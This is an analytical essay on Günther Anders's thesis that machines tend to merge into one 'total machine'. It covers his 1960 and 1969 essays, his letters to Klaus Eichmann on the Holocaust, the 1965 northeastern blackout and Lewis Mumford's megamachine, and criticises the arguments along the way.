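# Günther Anders on the merging of all machines into one "total machine"

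## Günther Anders and his first statement of the thesis, 1956 to 1960

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German-Jewish philosopher who wrote mostly about what modern technology does to the people who build it and live with it. He argued that no machine works alone. Each machine depends on supplies, operators and buyers, and it runs better the more these surroundings themselves run like a machine. Machines therefore tend to join up, and if this process ever finished, there would be a single worldwide apparatus, with people among its parts and nothing outside it. Anders called this end state the "total machine".

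### Life, method and texts

Anders was born Günther Stern in Breslau (now Wrocław, Poland). He took his doctorate under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience. He left for Paris right after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 and reached the United States in 1936. There, according to the Anders scholar Christian Dries (2019), he got by as a private tutor and by working in factories and Hollywood costume stores. In 1950 he settled in Vienna and became a well-known opponent of nuclear weapons. In a 1979 interview he named four turning points in his thinking, which Enzo Traverso lists in the journal Historical Materialism: the First World War, Hitler's rise to power, the genocide of Europe's Jews, and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

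His best-known idea is the Promethean gap, named after the Titan who gave people fire. It is the distance between what people can make or do and what they can imagine, feel or answer for. Anders (1956) gave the hydrogen bomb as his example in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human"). He wrote that people can build the bomb without being able to picture what it would do, and can kill hundreds of thousands by bombing without being able to mourn them.

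Anders called his method "occasional philosophy". He started from something particular, such as a television set or a friend's embarrassment at a technical exhibition, and jumped to very general questions. He also exaggerated on purpose, and told the reader so.

Anders sketched his thesis about machines in the 1956 introduction and stated it fully in an essay called "The Obsolescence of Machines". The essay's first part dates from 1960 and its second, a set of ten theses, from 1969; Anders (1980), in *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II*, reprinted both. His two open letters to Klaus Eichmann, son of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, apply the thesis to mass murder. Christopher John Müller's English translation of the first volume came out in 2025, and Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, credits it with opening Anders's work to a much wider audience. A free English version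 of the second volume is available on the website libcom. It includes a Spanish translator's notes, so it seems to have been translated from Spanish. Anders planned a third volume but never published it.

### The argument of 1960

The 1956 sketch starts with a heckler's objection. Anders had criticised radio and television at a conference, and someone called out that people are free to switch the set off or not to buy one. Anders disagreed. He thought Americans were right to call certain goods "musts", because the appliances in a person's life depend on each other, and going without one unsettles all the rest. From this he concluded that single devices do not exist. Each is a screw in a system of devices, where it partly meets the needs of other devices and partly creates a need for new ones. In his view, the system as a whole, the "macro-device", is the world people live in, not a tool they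 could pick up for a purpose of their own choosing.

The sketch claims that machines depend on other machines. A refrigerator needs a power station, but nothing in the sketch implies that the two are merging. The 1960 essay adds the claim that machines are merging, and argues for it.

Anders begins with the company, which has to coordinate the work of its teams and uses telephones, punch-card tabulators and countless other devices to do it. He writes that such a company is an apparatus just as literally as the machines on its factory floor are. He ranks it higher than those machines because, in his view, an apparatus comes closer to its own ideal the more energies and efforts it unites. He uses "apparatus" for any organised whole that works like a machine, whether it consists of devices, people or both. Much of his argument depends on this definition, since it lets him treat machines, companies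 and whole economies as the same kind of thing.

Anders then extends the argument beyond the firm. A device in a factory runs smoothly only if the factory does, and the factory only if its suppliers and customers do. A machine cut off from all this, he adds, would lack both the materials and a reason to work. So every large apparatus has to coordinate with other large ones, and eventually with all of them. He then ascribes to the apparatuses themselves the goal of reaching a state in which only one of them exists.

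Anders waits until the last section of the essay to explain why coordination should end in merger. There he imagines a "sociology of things" whose axiom is that there is no such thing as an individual machine. A machine on its own, like Robinson Crusoe on his island, would be useless, because it needs raw materials, producers, consumers, other machines of its type and channels for its waste.

A bottling machine (the example is not Anders's) stands idle if the bottles arrive irregularly, the voltage drops or the lorries come late. It would work best in surroundings that ran exactly as evenly as it does, and such surroundings would amount to a second, larger machine built around the first. Ideally, the whole world would be adapted to the bottling machine. But the printing press next door would also need a world adapted to it, as would millions of other machines, and they all depend on the same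 power, roads, workers and buyers. According to Anders, every machine can have suitable surroundings only if all of them become parts of one great machine, in which each loses its independence but functions perfectly.

Anders called this union a *Volksgemeinschaft der Apparate*, which the English version renders as a "popular community" of the machines. Felix Maschewski and Anna-Verena Nosthoff quote the German phrase in the journal issue that Dries introduced in *Günther Anders aktuell* (2018). *Volksgemeinschaft*, "people's community", was the Nazi term for a nation in which the individual counts only as a member. Anders echoes it deliberately. He recalls a song of the SA, the Nazi storm troopers, with its refrain about tomorrow and the whole world, and asserts that the storm troopers were only repeating what machines had sung before them. By technological totalitarianism he means that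 the drive to absorb everything belongs first to machines and only then to political regimes. In the 1960 essay he asserts this on the basis of a resemblance between the two kinds of expansion, without explaining how one produced the other.

The phrase "everything works" now means that a particular apparatus has no breakdowns. If the merger were complete, it would mean that everything, including people, has a function in a single apparatus with nothing outside it. Anders expresses this as the equation "apparatus = world". He concedes that it does not hold yet, but he thinks that one can understand present machines only in light of that future, as candidates for a place in the total machine.

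He then sums up what exists from a machine's point of view in a Latin formula, *esse = capi*, "to be is to be seized", which plays on Bishop Berkeley's doctrine that to be is to be perceived. Energy, things and people count only as material to requisition, whether they end up as raw material, components or customers, because the process needs customers too.

There is some truth in this. A punch-card tabulator registers the holes in a card and nothing else about the person the card describes. But Anders describes machines as both indifferent to what lies outside them and eager to absorb it. A little further on, he writes that even the smallest piece of the world they have not yet occupied makes them anxious, yet something that does not exist for a machine can hardly worry it. The text allows a way around this, because Anders also writes that machines treat every single thing as a *potential*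 part. In that case the formula excludes nothing, and only the claim about expansion remains, which depends on the coordination argument.

### Does the merger follow?

The bottling machine needs its surroundings to behave predictably at the few points where they touch it. The voltage has to stay within a range, and the bottles have to have the right neck and arrive on time. None of this requires the bottling plant and the glassworks to share an owner, a plan or a control system. A common standard for bottle necks ensures that the bottles fit, and a contract with a penalty for late delivery solves much of the timing problem. Prices roughly match the number of bottles to the number of drinkers. Because the plant and the glassworks have not merged, another glassworks that follows the same standard can step in if the first burns down, which makes the supply of bottles more reliable.

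Each machine's need for reliable surroundings does not imply that all machines must become one. Anders considers only two possibilities: every machine gets a world built to suit it, which is impossible, or all machines become parts of a single great machine. He leaves out the ordinary case, in which machines with different owners and purposes connect through agreed interfaces and otherwise operate independently.

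A defender could reply that a smoothly running market with common standards is already an apparatus in Anders's broad sense. Perhaps it is, since he said that the distinction between technical and social structures no longer applied. But the conclusion that "all machines belong to one apparatus" would then be much weaker. It would mean only that machines depend on each other in an orderly way, which Anders had already claimed in 1956. In the 1960 essay he goes well beyond that. He calls the final state "monocratic", meaning that one power rules in it, and denies that anything could stand outside it. His alarm depends on this stronger claim, which his premises don't support.

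The strong reading is nearly right in some cases. Generators on a single alternating-current network have to turn in step, and an engineer can reasonably describe the whole network as one machine. A railway with central signalling also comes close, but the furniture trade does not. How tightly a given set of machines has to couple seems to need studying case by case, and Anders's argument from the nature of machines as such gives no way of telling the cases apart.

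Anders saw elsewhere that the form of coordination matters. In the chapter just before the essay in the 1980 volume, he asks whether a planned economy, with technology determining the plan, might serve human needs as badly as capitalism does. He even wonders whether a pluralistic economy, which planners must regard as disorder, would leave more loopholes and with them a few last chances of freedom. The question embarrassed him because he thought it sounded ultra-reactionary, but he called it cowardice to avoid it. He then drops it because he thinks East and West are converging anyway and nothing can stop them. He should have given the loopholes more attention, because if a pluralistic arrangement can keep machines supplied and still leave gaps, then reliable surroundings do not require total absorption.

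Anders also reached the idea of a single machine by a separate argument, which starts from efficiency rather than coordination. It appears in the essay "Die Frist" ("The Respite"), from which Dries quotes at length. Technology, he argues, aims at the greatest effect for the least human effort, so the best machine would make people and all other machines superfluous and do everything itself as a solitary "Behemoth". The other machines would therefore disappear, whereas in the 1960 essay they remain as parts. People plainly want to save effort, but it does not follow that one machine would be the best at every task, and engineers often save effort by building machines that do only one thing.

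On the most cautious reading, the "dream of the machines" means only that a machine's output rises as its surroundings become more regular. This is true of most machines and does not require them to want anything. It also would not make a machine expand, since a bottling machine that stands idle for lack of bottles does not take over a glassworks.

Machines move toward merging only when people act. An owner loses money every hour a machine sits idle, and so presses suppliers, signs longer contracts or buys the glassworks outright. The tendency Anders describes is real and familiar in this form, but it depends on the owner's calculation, which can also favor stopping. Owning a glassworks is expensive, and at some point another step of integration costs more than the idle hours it would save.

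Something like natural selection could also push the economy towards merger, whatever anyone intends, if firms that integrate outlast firms that do not. This is probably the most promising way to make the thesis literal. Anders comes near it when he writes that an apparatus must coordinate with others to keep functioning and succeed, but he does not develop the idea. It would need evidence that more integration continues to help firms survive at every size.

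Dries thinks Anders meant more than any of this. On his reading, Anders meant the talk of machine agency literally, though it sounds metaphorical, and took technology for a social actor, a "pseudo-person" with principles and programmes of action built in. The claim that these are built in has some merit, because a device favours some uses over others before anyone switches it on, and people who organise their work around it take on its requirements. But requirements are not aims, and the merger argument works only if the machines have an aim in common.

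Anders wrote in 1956 that his essays would seem like exaggerations because they were exaggerations. Some things are invisible to the naked eye, he argued, so we can either enlarge them or give up on knowing them. Changes still under way have blurred outlines, so he projected them forward and described the end point as if it had already been reached. Dries's *Übertreibung und Montage* (2012) collects later versions of this defence. In these, Anders says that a writer should exaggerate a thing by as much as other people usually play it down, and may even treat a possibility as a fact without knowing whether it will ever come about. Anyone who objects to that, Anders added, would also have to object to microscopes and laboratory experiments, because an experimenter too isolates and arranges things in ways that never occur in nature.

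The defence works against the objection "but this is not so yet". Pointing to a machine that stands outside the great apparatus does not refute the essay, and "Die Frist" makes the same point about its own end state, where the tendency counts even if people only ever approach the goal. The objection about standards and markets, however, disputes where the trend leads, and extending a trend cannot settle that. The comparison with microscopes fails here. A microscope enlarges what is on the slide by a known factor, and a second microscope can check the first. An experiment can prove the experimenter wrong. Anders's picture of the total machine enlarges a trend by an unknown factor in a direction he chose himself, and he names no observation that would count against it.

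The philosopher Hans Jonas, who had also studied with Martin Heidegger, had similar doubts. In a letter of April 1980, which *Übertreibung und Montage* prints in a note, he asked Anders whether constantly pushing every sound insight to its extreme harmed the cause they shared. Jonas thought it made the writer look idiosyncratic and deafened the reader. In his view, the more complex and monstrous things become, the more carefully one has to record the pluses and minuses. He allowed that this might be a difference of temperament.

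In the 1960 essay, Anders observes that if all machines were parts of one, a breakdown anywhere would spread through the whole and paralyse it. Careful accounting would have helped him most with this problem. A simple calculation supports his point. If a thousand parts each work 99.9 percent of the time, independently of one another, and the whole stops whenever any part does, the whole runs about 37 percent of the time.

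Anders concludes that it would not be in the total machine's interest to become "totally total". It would have to leave its parts some independence, and he imagines it telling each part that it needs the part wholly, but in an emergency does not need it. Maschewski and Nosthoff, in the issue that Dries introduced, see this as a sign of how close Anders was to cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback, since a system that preserves itself has to control how much freedom its parts have. Anders stops there and leaves the matter to his imaginary sociology of things. He returned to the subject of breakdowns in 1969, after a real breakdown had occurred.

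But the concession weakens his argument more than he admits. In that argument, machines merge for the sake of reliability. If complete merger makes the whole less reliable, then the best surroundings for a machine are more loosely joined, and the pressure to merge should weaken, or even reverse, well before "apparatus = world". Parts that can do without each other in an emergency, with spare suppliers and clean breaks between them, look much like the loosely coupled arrangement he had left out.

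Anders nevertheless ends the essay by writing that the fight for the community of machines, though not yet won, has been going on since the first machine and "certainly can no longer fail". Nothing earlier in the essay supports this certainty. His argument gives the people who run machines a reason to make the machines' surroundings more regular, but the passage on breakdowns gives them a reason to stop short of a full merger. His method does not support the prediction either. He describes a possibility as a fact in order to make it visible, and that description is not evidence that it will happen.

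## People as machine parts: the letters to Klaus Eichmann, 1964 and 1988

Adolf Eichmann (1906–1962) was the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews from German-controlled Europe to the extermination camps. After the war he escaped to Argentina and lived there as Ricardo Klement until Israeli agents seized him in 1960. A court in Jerusalem tried him the next year, and Israel hanged him on the night of 31 May 1962. Soon afterwards Anders wrote a long open letter to Eichmann's eldest son, Klaus, then in his mid-twenties, which was published as a small book, *Wir Eichmannsöhne* ("We, Sons of Eichmann"), in 1964. Klaus never answered. At 85, Anders wrote to him again, and the second edition of 1988 contains both letters.

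Anders told Klaus that he had lost his father twice, first through the execution and again on the day Klaus understood that "he is he", that the father he knew at home and the organiser of mass murder were the same man. Anders thought the second loss made mourning impossible, because nobody can mourn a person he cannot respect. Garcia (2024) recounts in *Nós, os filhos de Eichmann* that Anders did not think guilt passes from father to son, and was even willing to count Klaus as one more victim after the six million. But he also thought that being Eichmann's son gave Klaus no right to side with him. He asked Klaus to renounce his father and join the movement against nuclear weapons.

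Anders included that last request in a letter about the Holocaust because he was looking for those causes of the crime that had outlived Hitler's regime, and he believed they were at work in the preparation of nuclear war.

### The two roots of "the monstrous"

Anders uses "the monstrous" (*das Monströse*) to mean the institutional, factory-like killing of human beings and the fact that there were people ready to direct it and carry it out. He calls these people "Eichmanns" and, according to Fuchs in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, describes them as servile, disgraceful, stubborn, greedy and cowardly. Such vices are as old as mankind, so they can't explain why killing took this form in the twentieth century. Anders names two roots of the monstrous that he considers modern.

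One is the Promethean gap, which he turns into a rule in the letter. The murder of one person fills us with horror, news of ten murders may still touch us, and six million remains a number. He thinks that our sense of responsibility also weakens as the effect of an action grows. Beyond a certain size it disappears, and so does the inhibition that would stop a man from killing his neighbour. Anders calls this rule "infernal" and considers the failure of feeling even worse than the six million deaths, because it allows such things to happen again.

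The rule applies to totals, however. Someone who feels nothing at the number six million can still feel horror at one family on a station platform, and the total is made up entirely of such cases. The rule can stop a perpetrator from feeling horror only if something hides the individual cases from him.

The other root Anders names is the transformation of the world into a machine, a thesis he admits sounds adventurous. He reasons as he did in 1960, but now calls every machine "expansionist" and writes that it builds itself a colonial empire of suppliers, service crews and consumers.

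The letter is more explicit than the 1960 essay about what happens to the people in these empires. In the translation given in Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism*, they may "be forced into the role of machine-parts, raw materials or virtual waste", or be pressed to reduce others to these roles. Anders calls people who live as parts *mit-maschinell*, "co-machinistic". Aquino (2023), in *Günther Anders chega ao Brasil para impedir o fim do mundo*, explains that such people have to match the machine's performance to keep it running, so its reliability becomes the standard for their own work. Even a clerk who never touches a machine is co-machinistic if he judges the day by whether the files moved on time.

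A railway scheduler in 1942 can illustrate how the two roots combine. Eichmann's office asks the Reichsbahn, the German state railway, for a special train to take a thousand people east on a certain date. The scheduler has to find a locomotive and wagons, fit the train in between troop transports and freight, and notify the stations along the line. The railway bills the SS a one-way fare for each passenger. If the train arrives on time, the scheduler has done his job well, using the same skills he would use for a holiday train. He never encounters an individual death, because his task ends at the timetable. If a colleague tells him how many people have died, the number is too large for him to feel anything. He therefore feels no inner resistance in either case. In Anders's terms, he is a machine part, the deportees whom the SS selects for forced labour are raw material, and those it sends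 straight to the gas chambers are waste.

The timetable also shows a limit of this explanation. It listed full trains going east and empty ones coming back, so a scheduler who thought about it for five minutes had reason to suspect something terrible, whether or not he could picture it. Anders explains well why a person in this position might feel nothing, but he doesn't show that such a person could not have known, and people often decide not to find out.

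Marrades (2020), in *Sobre la 'normalidad' de Auschwitz*, uses the idea more cautiously. He combines Anders's theory of the morality of collaboration with Max Weber's account of modern bureaucracy, and looks for habits of the industrial firm that may have helped make the abnormal seem normal. This claim fits the railway example and leaves room for other causes.

Much modern work is structured like the scheduler's, which is why Anders tells Klaus that the "Eichmann problem" does not belong to the past. We are all, he writes, "sons of Eichmann, or at the very least sons of an Eichmann world". He is describing a situation rather than assigning shared guilt. Anders expected millions of people to take jobs that help prepare the destruction of whole populations, and he called such workers innocent accomplices.

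### Technological totalitarianism

Anders writes in the letter that the "millenarian empire of technological totalitarianism" will have arrived once people are nothing but elements of the machine. The wording recalls Hitler's thousand-year Reich. He predicts that later generations will look back on that Reich as a dress rehearsal decorated with a pathetic ideology. He had pointed out the resemblance in 1960, but in a footnote to the 1969 part of "The Obsolescence of Machines" he goes further and claims that political totalitarianism is only an effect and a variant of technical totalitarianism. He also says that governments which claim to defend the free world against totalitarianism are deceiving others or themselves, since they leave its technical source alone.

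Railways, card indexes and gas chambers help to explain how a state could kill millions of people within a few years, but not why it chose the Jews. A state that treated everyone as a potential machine part would have had no reason to carry tailors and doctors across a continent to their deaths in the middle of a war, on trains that the army could have used. Somebody first had to decide that these people were waste, and in Germany antisemites did. Britain and the United States had comparable machines but did not carry out such a programme.

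Anders would have answered with Hiroshima, which he thought had the same roots. But the atomic bombing ended when Japan surrendered, while the Jews could not have ended the deportations by surrendering. The Germans and their helpers also shot well over a million Jews at close range, with little machinery between killer and victim.

*The Banality of Evil* (2014), an essay on the Eichmann debate, objects that abstractions such as "modernity" and "bureaucracy" almost entirely obscure the crime's anti-Jewish character. It mainly criticizes Hannah Arendt, Anders's former wife, who reported on the trial and found Eichmann terrifyingly normal. The objection applies at least as much to Anders, because he treats Nazi ideology as incidental.

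Eichmann himself makes a poor example of a machine part, because he had real discretion. In court he said that he had only obeyed, and in his written plea for a pardon he asked for a line to be drawn between the responsible leaders and mere instruments like himself. But according to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial institution, when a German Jew applied to leave the country, the Foreign Ministry asked Eichmann, and his opinion settled the matter. A machine part would have stopped when trains were lacking in the autumn of 1944, but Eichmann sent tens of thousands of Jews from Budapest towards Austria on foot.

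Adolf Eichmann had also explained himself before his trial, in Argentina, where he talked for hours into the tape recorder of Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. His audience was a circle of old Nazis that included Himmler's former chief adjutant. The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth reconstructed these sessions from the surviving transcripts, tapes and notes, and found a convinced and well-informed antisemite. Eichmann told the group that he would have been satisfied if they had killed all 10.3 million Jews in the SS's statistics, so the size of the crime did not numb him here.

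The Hannah Arendt Center's *Excerpts from the Sassen Papers* warns that the published extracts are tainted, since Sassen assembled them and sold them to a magazine. Eichmann also had a motive to boast to old comrades in Argentina, and to play down his role when he was in Jerusalem. His conduct in office fits what he said in Argentina better.

In one of the extracts, Eichmann describes riding out one morning and watching the end of a mass killing. He went back to work after seeing what the division of labour is supposed to hide. Anders could have known some of this, because the American magazine Life printed Eichmann's account months before the trial opened, and Anders wrote his letter after it had ended.

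The theory therefore fits the scheduler much better than it fits Eichmann. It can explain why so many people with no strong hatred of Jews did their share of the work. But the men who set the goal believed in it, and without these men the scheduler would have gone on planning ordinary trains.

### What a person can still refuse

Anders did not excuse Eichmann. He wrote that Eichmann's guilt "remains monstrous", because he was not one of the millions of workers whose specialised tasks had left them unable to picture the result. As a planner, Eichmann had to have the outcome in mind.

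Anders's general view of responsibility starts from the failure of imagination. He thinks that when a man tries and fails to picture what his work contributes to, the shock can warn him that he may be taking part in something monstrous. The man can then examine his position, refuse to go on, or fight the undertaking. Anyone who has this experience has left the zone in which one can "become an Eichmann". On this account, Adolf Eichmann had the same chance and turned it into an excuse. Aquino quotes the reasoning Anders attributes to him, that because he cannot see the millions before him, he can calmly have them gassed.

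Anders found the opposite case in Claude Eatherly, the American pilot who flew the weather plane over Hiroshima and gave the go-ahead for the bomb. Eatherly later broke down with guilt, although no court had accused him. In *Burning Conscience*, their published letters (Eatherly and Anders, 1962), Anders calls him Eichmann's "antipode", a man who "recognizes machinery as the fatal danger to conscience". Eatherly held himself responsible for his part instead of blaming the military machine.

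In practice, the alarm goes off too often. Nobody can picture everything that a vaccination campaign or a city's food supply brings about either, but that is no reason to resign from such work. Failing to imagine an effect shows that it is large, but not whether it is good or bad. The alarm is useful as a reason to find out, as the scheduler could have done by asking why the trains came back empty.

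Anders's insistence on refusal is also hard to reconcile with his footnote. If political totalitarianism is merely an effect of machines, it is unclear what one man's refusal could change, or why Eichmann should bear so much blame. Political Theology's essay denies that Anders was a technological determinist, on the ground that he never excuses people from responsibility. That is true of the letters, but it implies that machines make mass murder easier to organise and live with, while people still have to want it or go along with it. This claim is weaker than the one in the footnote, and the evidence supports it much better.

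By the second letter, in 1988, Anders was worried about people who denied or belittled Auschwitz. He told Klaus that Klaus had gained many new allies since the first letter, above all young Nazis. He also attacked journalists and historians who presented the Holocaust as one more cruelty among many, or as an echo of Bolshevik violence. West German historians had been arguing over that comparison since 1986. Anders wrote that it would itself be dirty to cancel Adolf Eichmann's dirty work against the dirty work of others. Unlike someone at a desk inside a process too large to picture, the people he accused here could look up what had happened, and he held them responsible for refusing to accept it.

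## The 1965 blackout, the ten theses and Mumford's megamachine

In 1960 Anders observed that if all machines were parts of one machine, a breakdown anywhere could stop everything. Five years later a blackout hit much of northeastern North America, and in 1969 he wrote the second part of "The Obsolescence of Machines" around it.

### The night of 9 November 1965

President Lyndon Johnson ordered an investigation the same night. The Federal Power Commission (1965) traced the failure to a relay at the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. A relay measures the flow on a power line and triggers a switch that disconnects the line if it detects a problem. Five lines ran north from the plant towards Toronto. In 1963, when these lines carried far less power, engineers had set the backup relays to act at about 375 megawatts. By November 1965 the average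 flow on one line had reached 356 megawatts, and the system's operators did not know about the setting. At 5:16 p.m. an ordinary fluctuation pushed the flow up to the limit. The relay disconnected the line, its load shifted to the other four, and they disconnected too, all within about three seconds.

About 1,500 megawatts of power that had been serving the Toronto area surged into New York State, where the lines could not carry it. Within four seconds of the first trip, the regional network had split into pieces, some with too much power and some with too little. New York City's utility, Consolidated Edison, had about 1,100 megawatts in reserve, but its steam plants could not raise their output fast enough. After twelve minutes, most of southern New York and lower New England had no electricity. The blackout covered 80,000 square miles and affected an estimated 30 million people in the United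 States and Canada. It lasted a few minutes in some places and more than half a day in others.

In the White House's *Statement by the President in Response to Federal Power Commission Report* (1965), Johnson said that nothing had shown the country's growing dependence on an uninterrupted flow of power as vividly as the blackout. Anders thought it also showed that individual machines had long since become appendages of a central machine. For that night, he writes, refrigerators were no longer refrigerators and trains no longer trains. He describes passengers stuck in the subway and office workers in lifts, and milk going sour in "so-called refrigerators". He also imagines a condemned man waiting for hours on an electric chair that does not work.

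Anders gets two things wrong about the event. He speaks of a minor breakdown in one corner of the grid, but nothing at Niagara had broken. The relay did what engineers had set it to do, but nobody remembered the setting while the flow was rising. The sociologist Charles Perrow later built a theory of accidents on failures of this general kind. Anders also writes that the entire grid collapsed, but the region that failed belonged to an interconnected system covering 39 states and Ontario, and the rest of that system ran normally. Even inside the region, a hydroelectric plant on the St. Lawrence River automatically dropped five of its sixteen generators and went on supplying nearby aluminium works and the city of Plattsburgh. Its designers had considered that it might lose its lines to Canada, whereas nobody had expected Niagara to lose all five of its lines at once.

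### Fewer machines, more devices

The first five of Anders's ten theses apply the coordination argument of 1960 repeatedly. He starts with a machine, M1, which depends on repairs, materials, power, transport and customers. M1 runs best if all these also run with mechanical precision, so in his view it tends to annex them, forming a larger machine, M2. But M2 has surroundings of its own, so the same reasoning leads to M3, then M4, with no limit in principle. Anders borrows Nietzsche's phrase "will to power" for this tendency and says he means it metaphorically.

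The step from M1 to M2 is open to the same objection as before, since a factory can get reliable supplies under contract without absorbing the supplier. But Anders now adds the claim that the number of *machines* is falling, because a device that cannot work without the others is only a part. He grants that every household that buys a washing machine adds to the stock of devices, and even speaks of an explosion of them. Suppose a dairy runs a pump, a cooler and a milking machine, each on its own engine. Anders would count three machines. If the dairy connects them all to the mains, he would count none of them separately, and buying ten more coolers would not raise the number of machines.

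This makes sense of the odd claim that machines are disappearing while shops sell more of them. But Anders treats dependence as mutual when it often runs one way. He writes that all the other parts of the grid depended on each appendage, just as it depended on them. That was true of the relay at Niagara, but the owner of a refrigerator in Brooklyn could have unplugged it at any time with no noticeable effect in Boston.

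Anders adds that machines lose rank when they join together, as people do when they become cogs. Compared with today's machines, he writes, those of the nineteenth century were still solitary and sovereign individuals. The process ends when everything belongs to one machine, identical with the world's system of production, and the plural "machines" no longer applies to anything. He can imagine only nuclear war stopping this process.

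### Reserves and the best size

The other five theses come after Anders's account of the blackout and are much more practical. He argues that the parts of a bigger machine are in more danger, so each part needs protection against a failure of the whole, and the whole against the failure of any part.

His best example is that cars kept moving in New York while electric trains stood still. He doesn't conclude that cars are independent, since they need petrol, which needs refineries, imports and favourable politics in the countries that have oil. But a car doesn't need a continuous supply, and a full tank will last through a night without electricity or a short strike at the refinery. Anders therefore says that a large system must leave each of its parts an emergency reserve, so that people can do without the centre for a while. This gives us a way, missing from the 1960 essay, to tell tight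 connections from loose ones by asking how long a part would keep working if its connection failed. A subway train would stop at once, while a hospital with a generator would keep working until the fuel ran out.

The blackout shows that a reserve must also be available in time, a condition Anders does not mention. According to the Federal Power Commission, the power plants in New England and southeastern New York together had about 1,650 megawatts in reserve, more than the initial shortfall of roughly 1,100. But most of it was in steam plants, which respond slowly, and it was needed within a few minutes.

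Anders also thinks that the danger grows with the size of the complex, but whether it does depends on the design. The earlier example of a thousand parts assumed that failures are independent. On the same assumption, if each of 100 parts has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day and any one failure can stop the whole, the whole has a 63 percent chance of stopping that day.

If two unconnected towns each have their own power plant, and each plant has a 1 percent chance of failing, each town has a 1 percent chance of losing power. If a line joins them and either plant can supply both towns, they lose power only when both plants fail. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent, a hundredth of the risk each town had before.

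But the line can also spread failures. Suppose there is a separate 0.5 percent chance that a disturbance on it knocks out both plants. Each town's chance of going dark is then about 0.51 percent, half of what it was alone. However, the towns now always go dark together, and the chance of that has risen about fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.51 percent. In this example, linking makes blackouts rarer for each town but makes blackouts that hit both more common. Anders does not separate the two effects. He is right that a bigger complex can fail on a bigger scale, but it doesn't follow that each part is in more danger than it would be alone.

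The commission's other cases show how interconnection can protect the power supply. In January 1964, high winds blew sheet metal into a substation in Kentucky and cut off a plant that was generating 1,250 megawatts, not much less than the surge at Niagara. Neighbouring systems made up the loss at once, and only a few industrial customers lost power. The network that collapsed in 1965 had also prevented earlier blackouts. When the commission reported in December, that network was still protecting New York City, which had temporarily lost 1,500 megawatts of its own capacity.

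So the commission came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Anders. It thought the links between the northeastern utilities were too weak, and wanted the companies to plan and run their network as a unit. Anders could point to this, since a large machine had failed and the engineers responded by asking for a more unified one. But they also wanted ways to split the network up. Consolidated Edison's operator on duty had full authority to cut the ties to other systems or to disconnect some customers, but no instructions on when to do either. Under the general guidelines, operators were to stay connected if at all possible but could also open an overloaded tie, and the city's system failed while the operator hesitated.

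In his ninth thesis, Anders comes close to the engineers' view. He writes that beyond a certain size, a complex may be uneconomical because the risk is too great. He adds that finding the best size will be one of the main tasks of planning, and that the best machine may be neither the smallest nor the largest.

This is hard to reconcile with a merger that nothing short of nuclear war can stop, a difficulty his 1960 remark on breakdowns had already raised. Growth beyond the best size must come from something other than the need for reliability, such as the human desire for profit or power. Anders could answer that he was describing a tendency in one place and giving advice in the other, and that people often ignore good advice. That is fair, but a tendency that good planning could halt is not unstoppable. He might also say that the total machine could consist of many medium-sized units, each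 with its own reserves. Such a system would be large, but its parts could run without it for a time, and Anders had defined the end state by their inability to do so.

Anders saw part of the problem. He writes that the expansion cannot go on steadily in ever wider circles, and he calls this contradiction in technology itself its "dialectic". But he still held to the prediction in 1979, when he repeated in a footnote to his introduction that the existing machines tend to grow into one. In the preface, he says he was pleasantly surprised to find that none of his theses contradicted another.

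The last thesis concerns poor countries. Anders denies that he is a machine-breaker and says that the lack of technology there is a far greater danger than its presence. It would be crazy, he writes, to preach suspicion of technology to a starving Indian whose country could be saved by mass-produced tractors. He leaves it to philosophy to find the point at which a "yes" to technology should become doubt or a plain "no". Here he assumes that somebody can say no, although a page earlier he warned readers not to take for granted that people can do as they like with technology.

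### "What can be made must be made"

By 1979 Anders had turned that warning into a rule. He claims that people now accept whatever is possible as compulsory, so that "what can be made must be made", and whatever has been made must also be used. His main example is the stock of weapons that could destroy humanity many times over, which meets no human need. The rule at least explains how the aims Anders attributes to machines could be fulfilled, because people do the building and have come to treat the command to build as moral.

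Anders knew that readers would bring up poison gas, and he argued in a footnote that it was no exception to his rule, since it had proved unusable in 1918 only because it endangered one's own troops. The Second World War is a harder case for him. Germany produced thousands of tons of the nerve agent tabun and never used it in battle, even when it was losing, probably in large part because it feared retaliation. If that fear also makes a weapon "unusable", then the rule can have no counterexample, because any weapon left in storage counts as unusable. Anders makes a similar allowance for nuclear arms when he counts a threat as a use. Without these allowances the rule is false, though there is often strong pressure to build what one can.

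The American historian and critic of technology Lewis Mumford (1895–1990) described the same habit but called it a compulsion. CounterPunch's *Homo Technomorphis* (2014) quotes his 1970 remark about a society that "meekly submits to every new technological demand". A compulsion is something people have and may get over, and this difference between Mumford and Anders appears throughout their writing about the great machine.

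### Mumford's megamachine

Mumford starts five thousand years earlier than Anders. In *The First Megamachine*, he argues that kings assembled the first great machine entirely from people, to build the pyramids of Egypt. He means "machine" literally. The engineer Franz Reuleaux had defined a machine as, roughly, a combination of resistant parts, each with a special function, that transmits motion and does work under human control, and Mumford thought gangs of men hauling stone on sledges fit that definition. They had little more than ramps and levers, yet the sides of the Great Pyramid, each about 755 feet long, differ by less than eight inches. Mumford put the workforce at 100,000, equivalent to about 10,000 horsepower. Archaeologists now usually estimate between twenty and thirty thousand workers, which if anything makes the feat of organisation more impressive.

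The king gave the orders, but he needed two organisations to make them effective. The priests had a monopoly on astronomy and other higher knowledge, and vouched for his divinity. The officials carried his commands down to the work gangs without altering them. Mumford (1967) calls kingship the machine's prime mover in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, and adds that force alone could not have kept the machine going, because the community had to consent or at least submit in awe. This made the machine fragile. When people stopped believing in the king, it fell apart like an army that has lost its chain of command.

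In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)*, Mumford (1970) describes the megamachine's return. European rulers centralised power, the modern state took over their claims, and conscription revived the forced service that the pharaohs had imposed. He calls war "the body and soul of the megamachine", because a constant threat of war holds together organisations that would otherwise act independently. In the United States during the Second World War, the president filled the role of the king and a secret group of scientists that of the priesthood. Afterwards, he argues, the Cold War, which cost more than fifty billion dollars a year, extended the system to universities and large parts of industry. This is the most convincing part of Mumford's argument, because an atomic bomb can't be built unless somebody orders it and pays for it.

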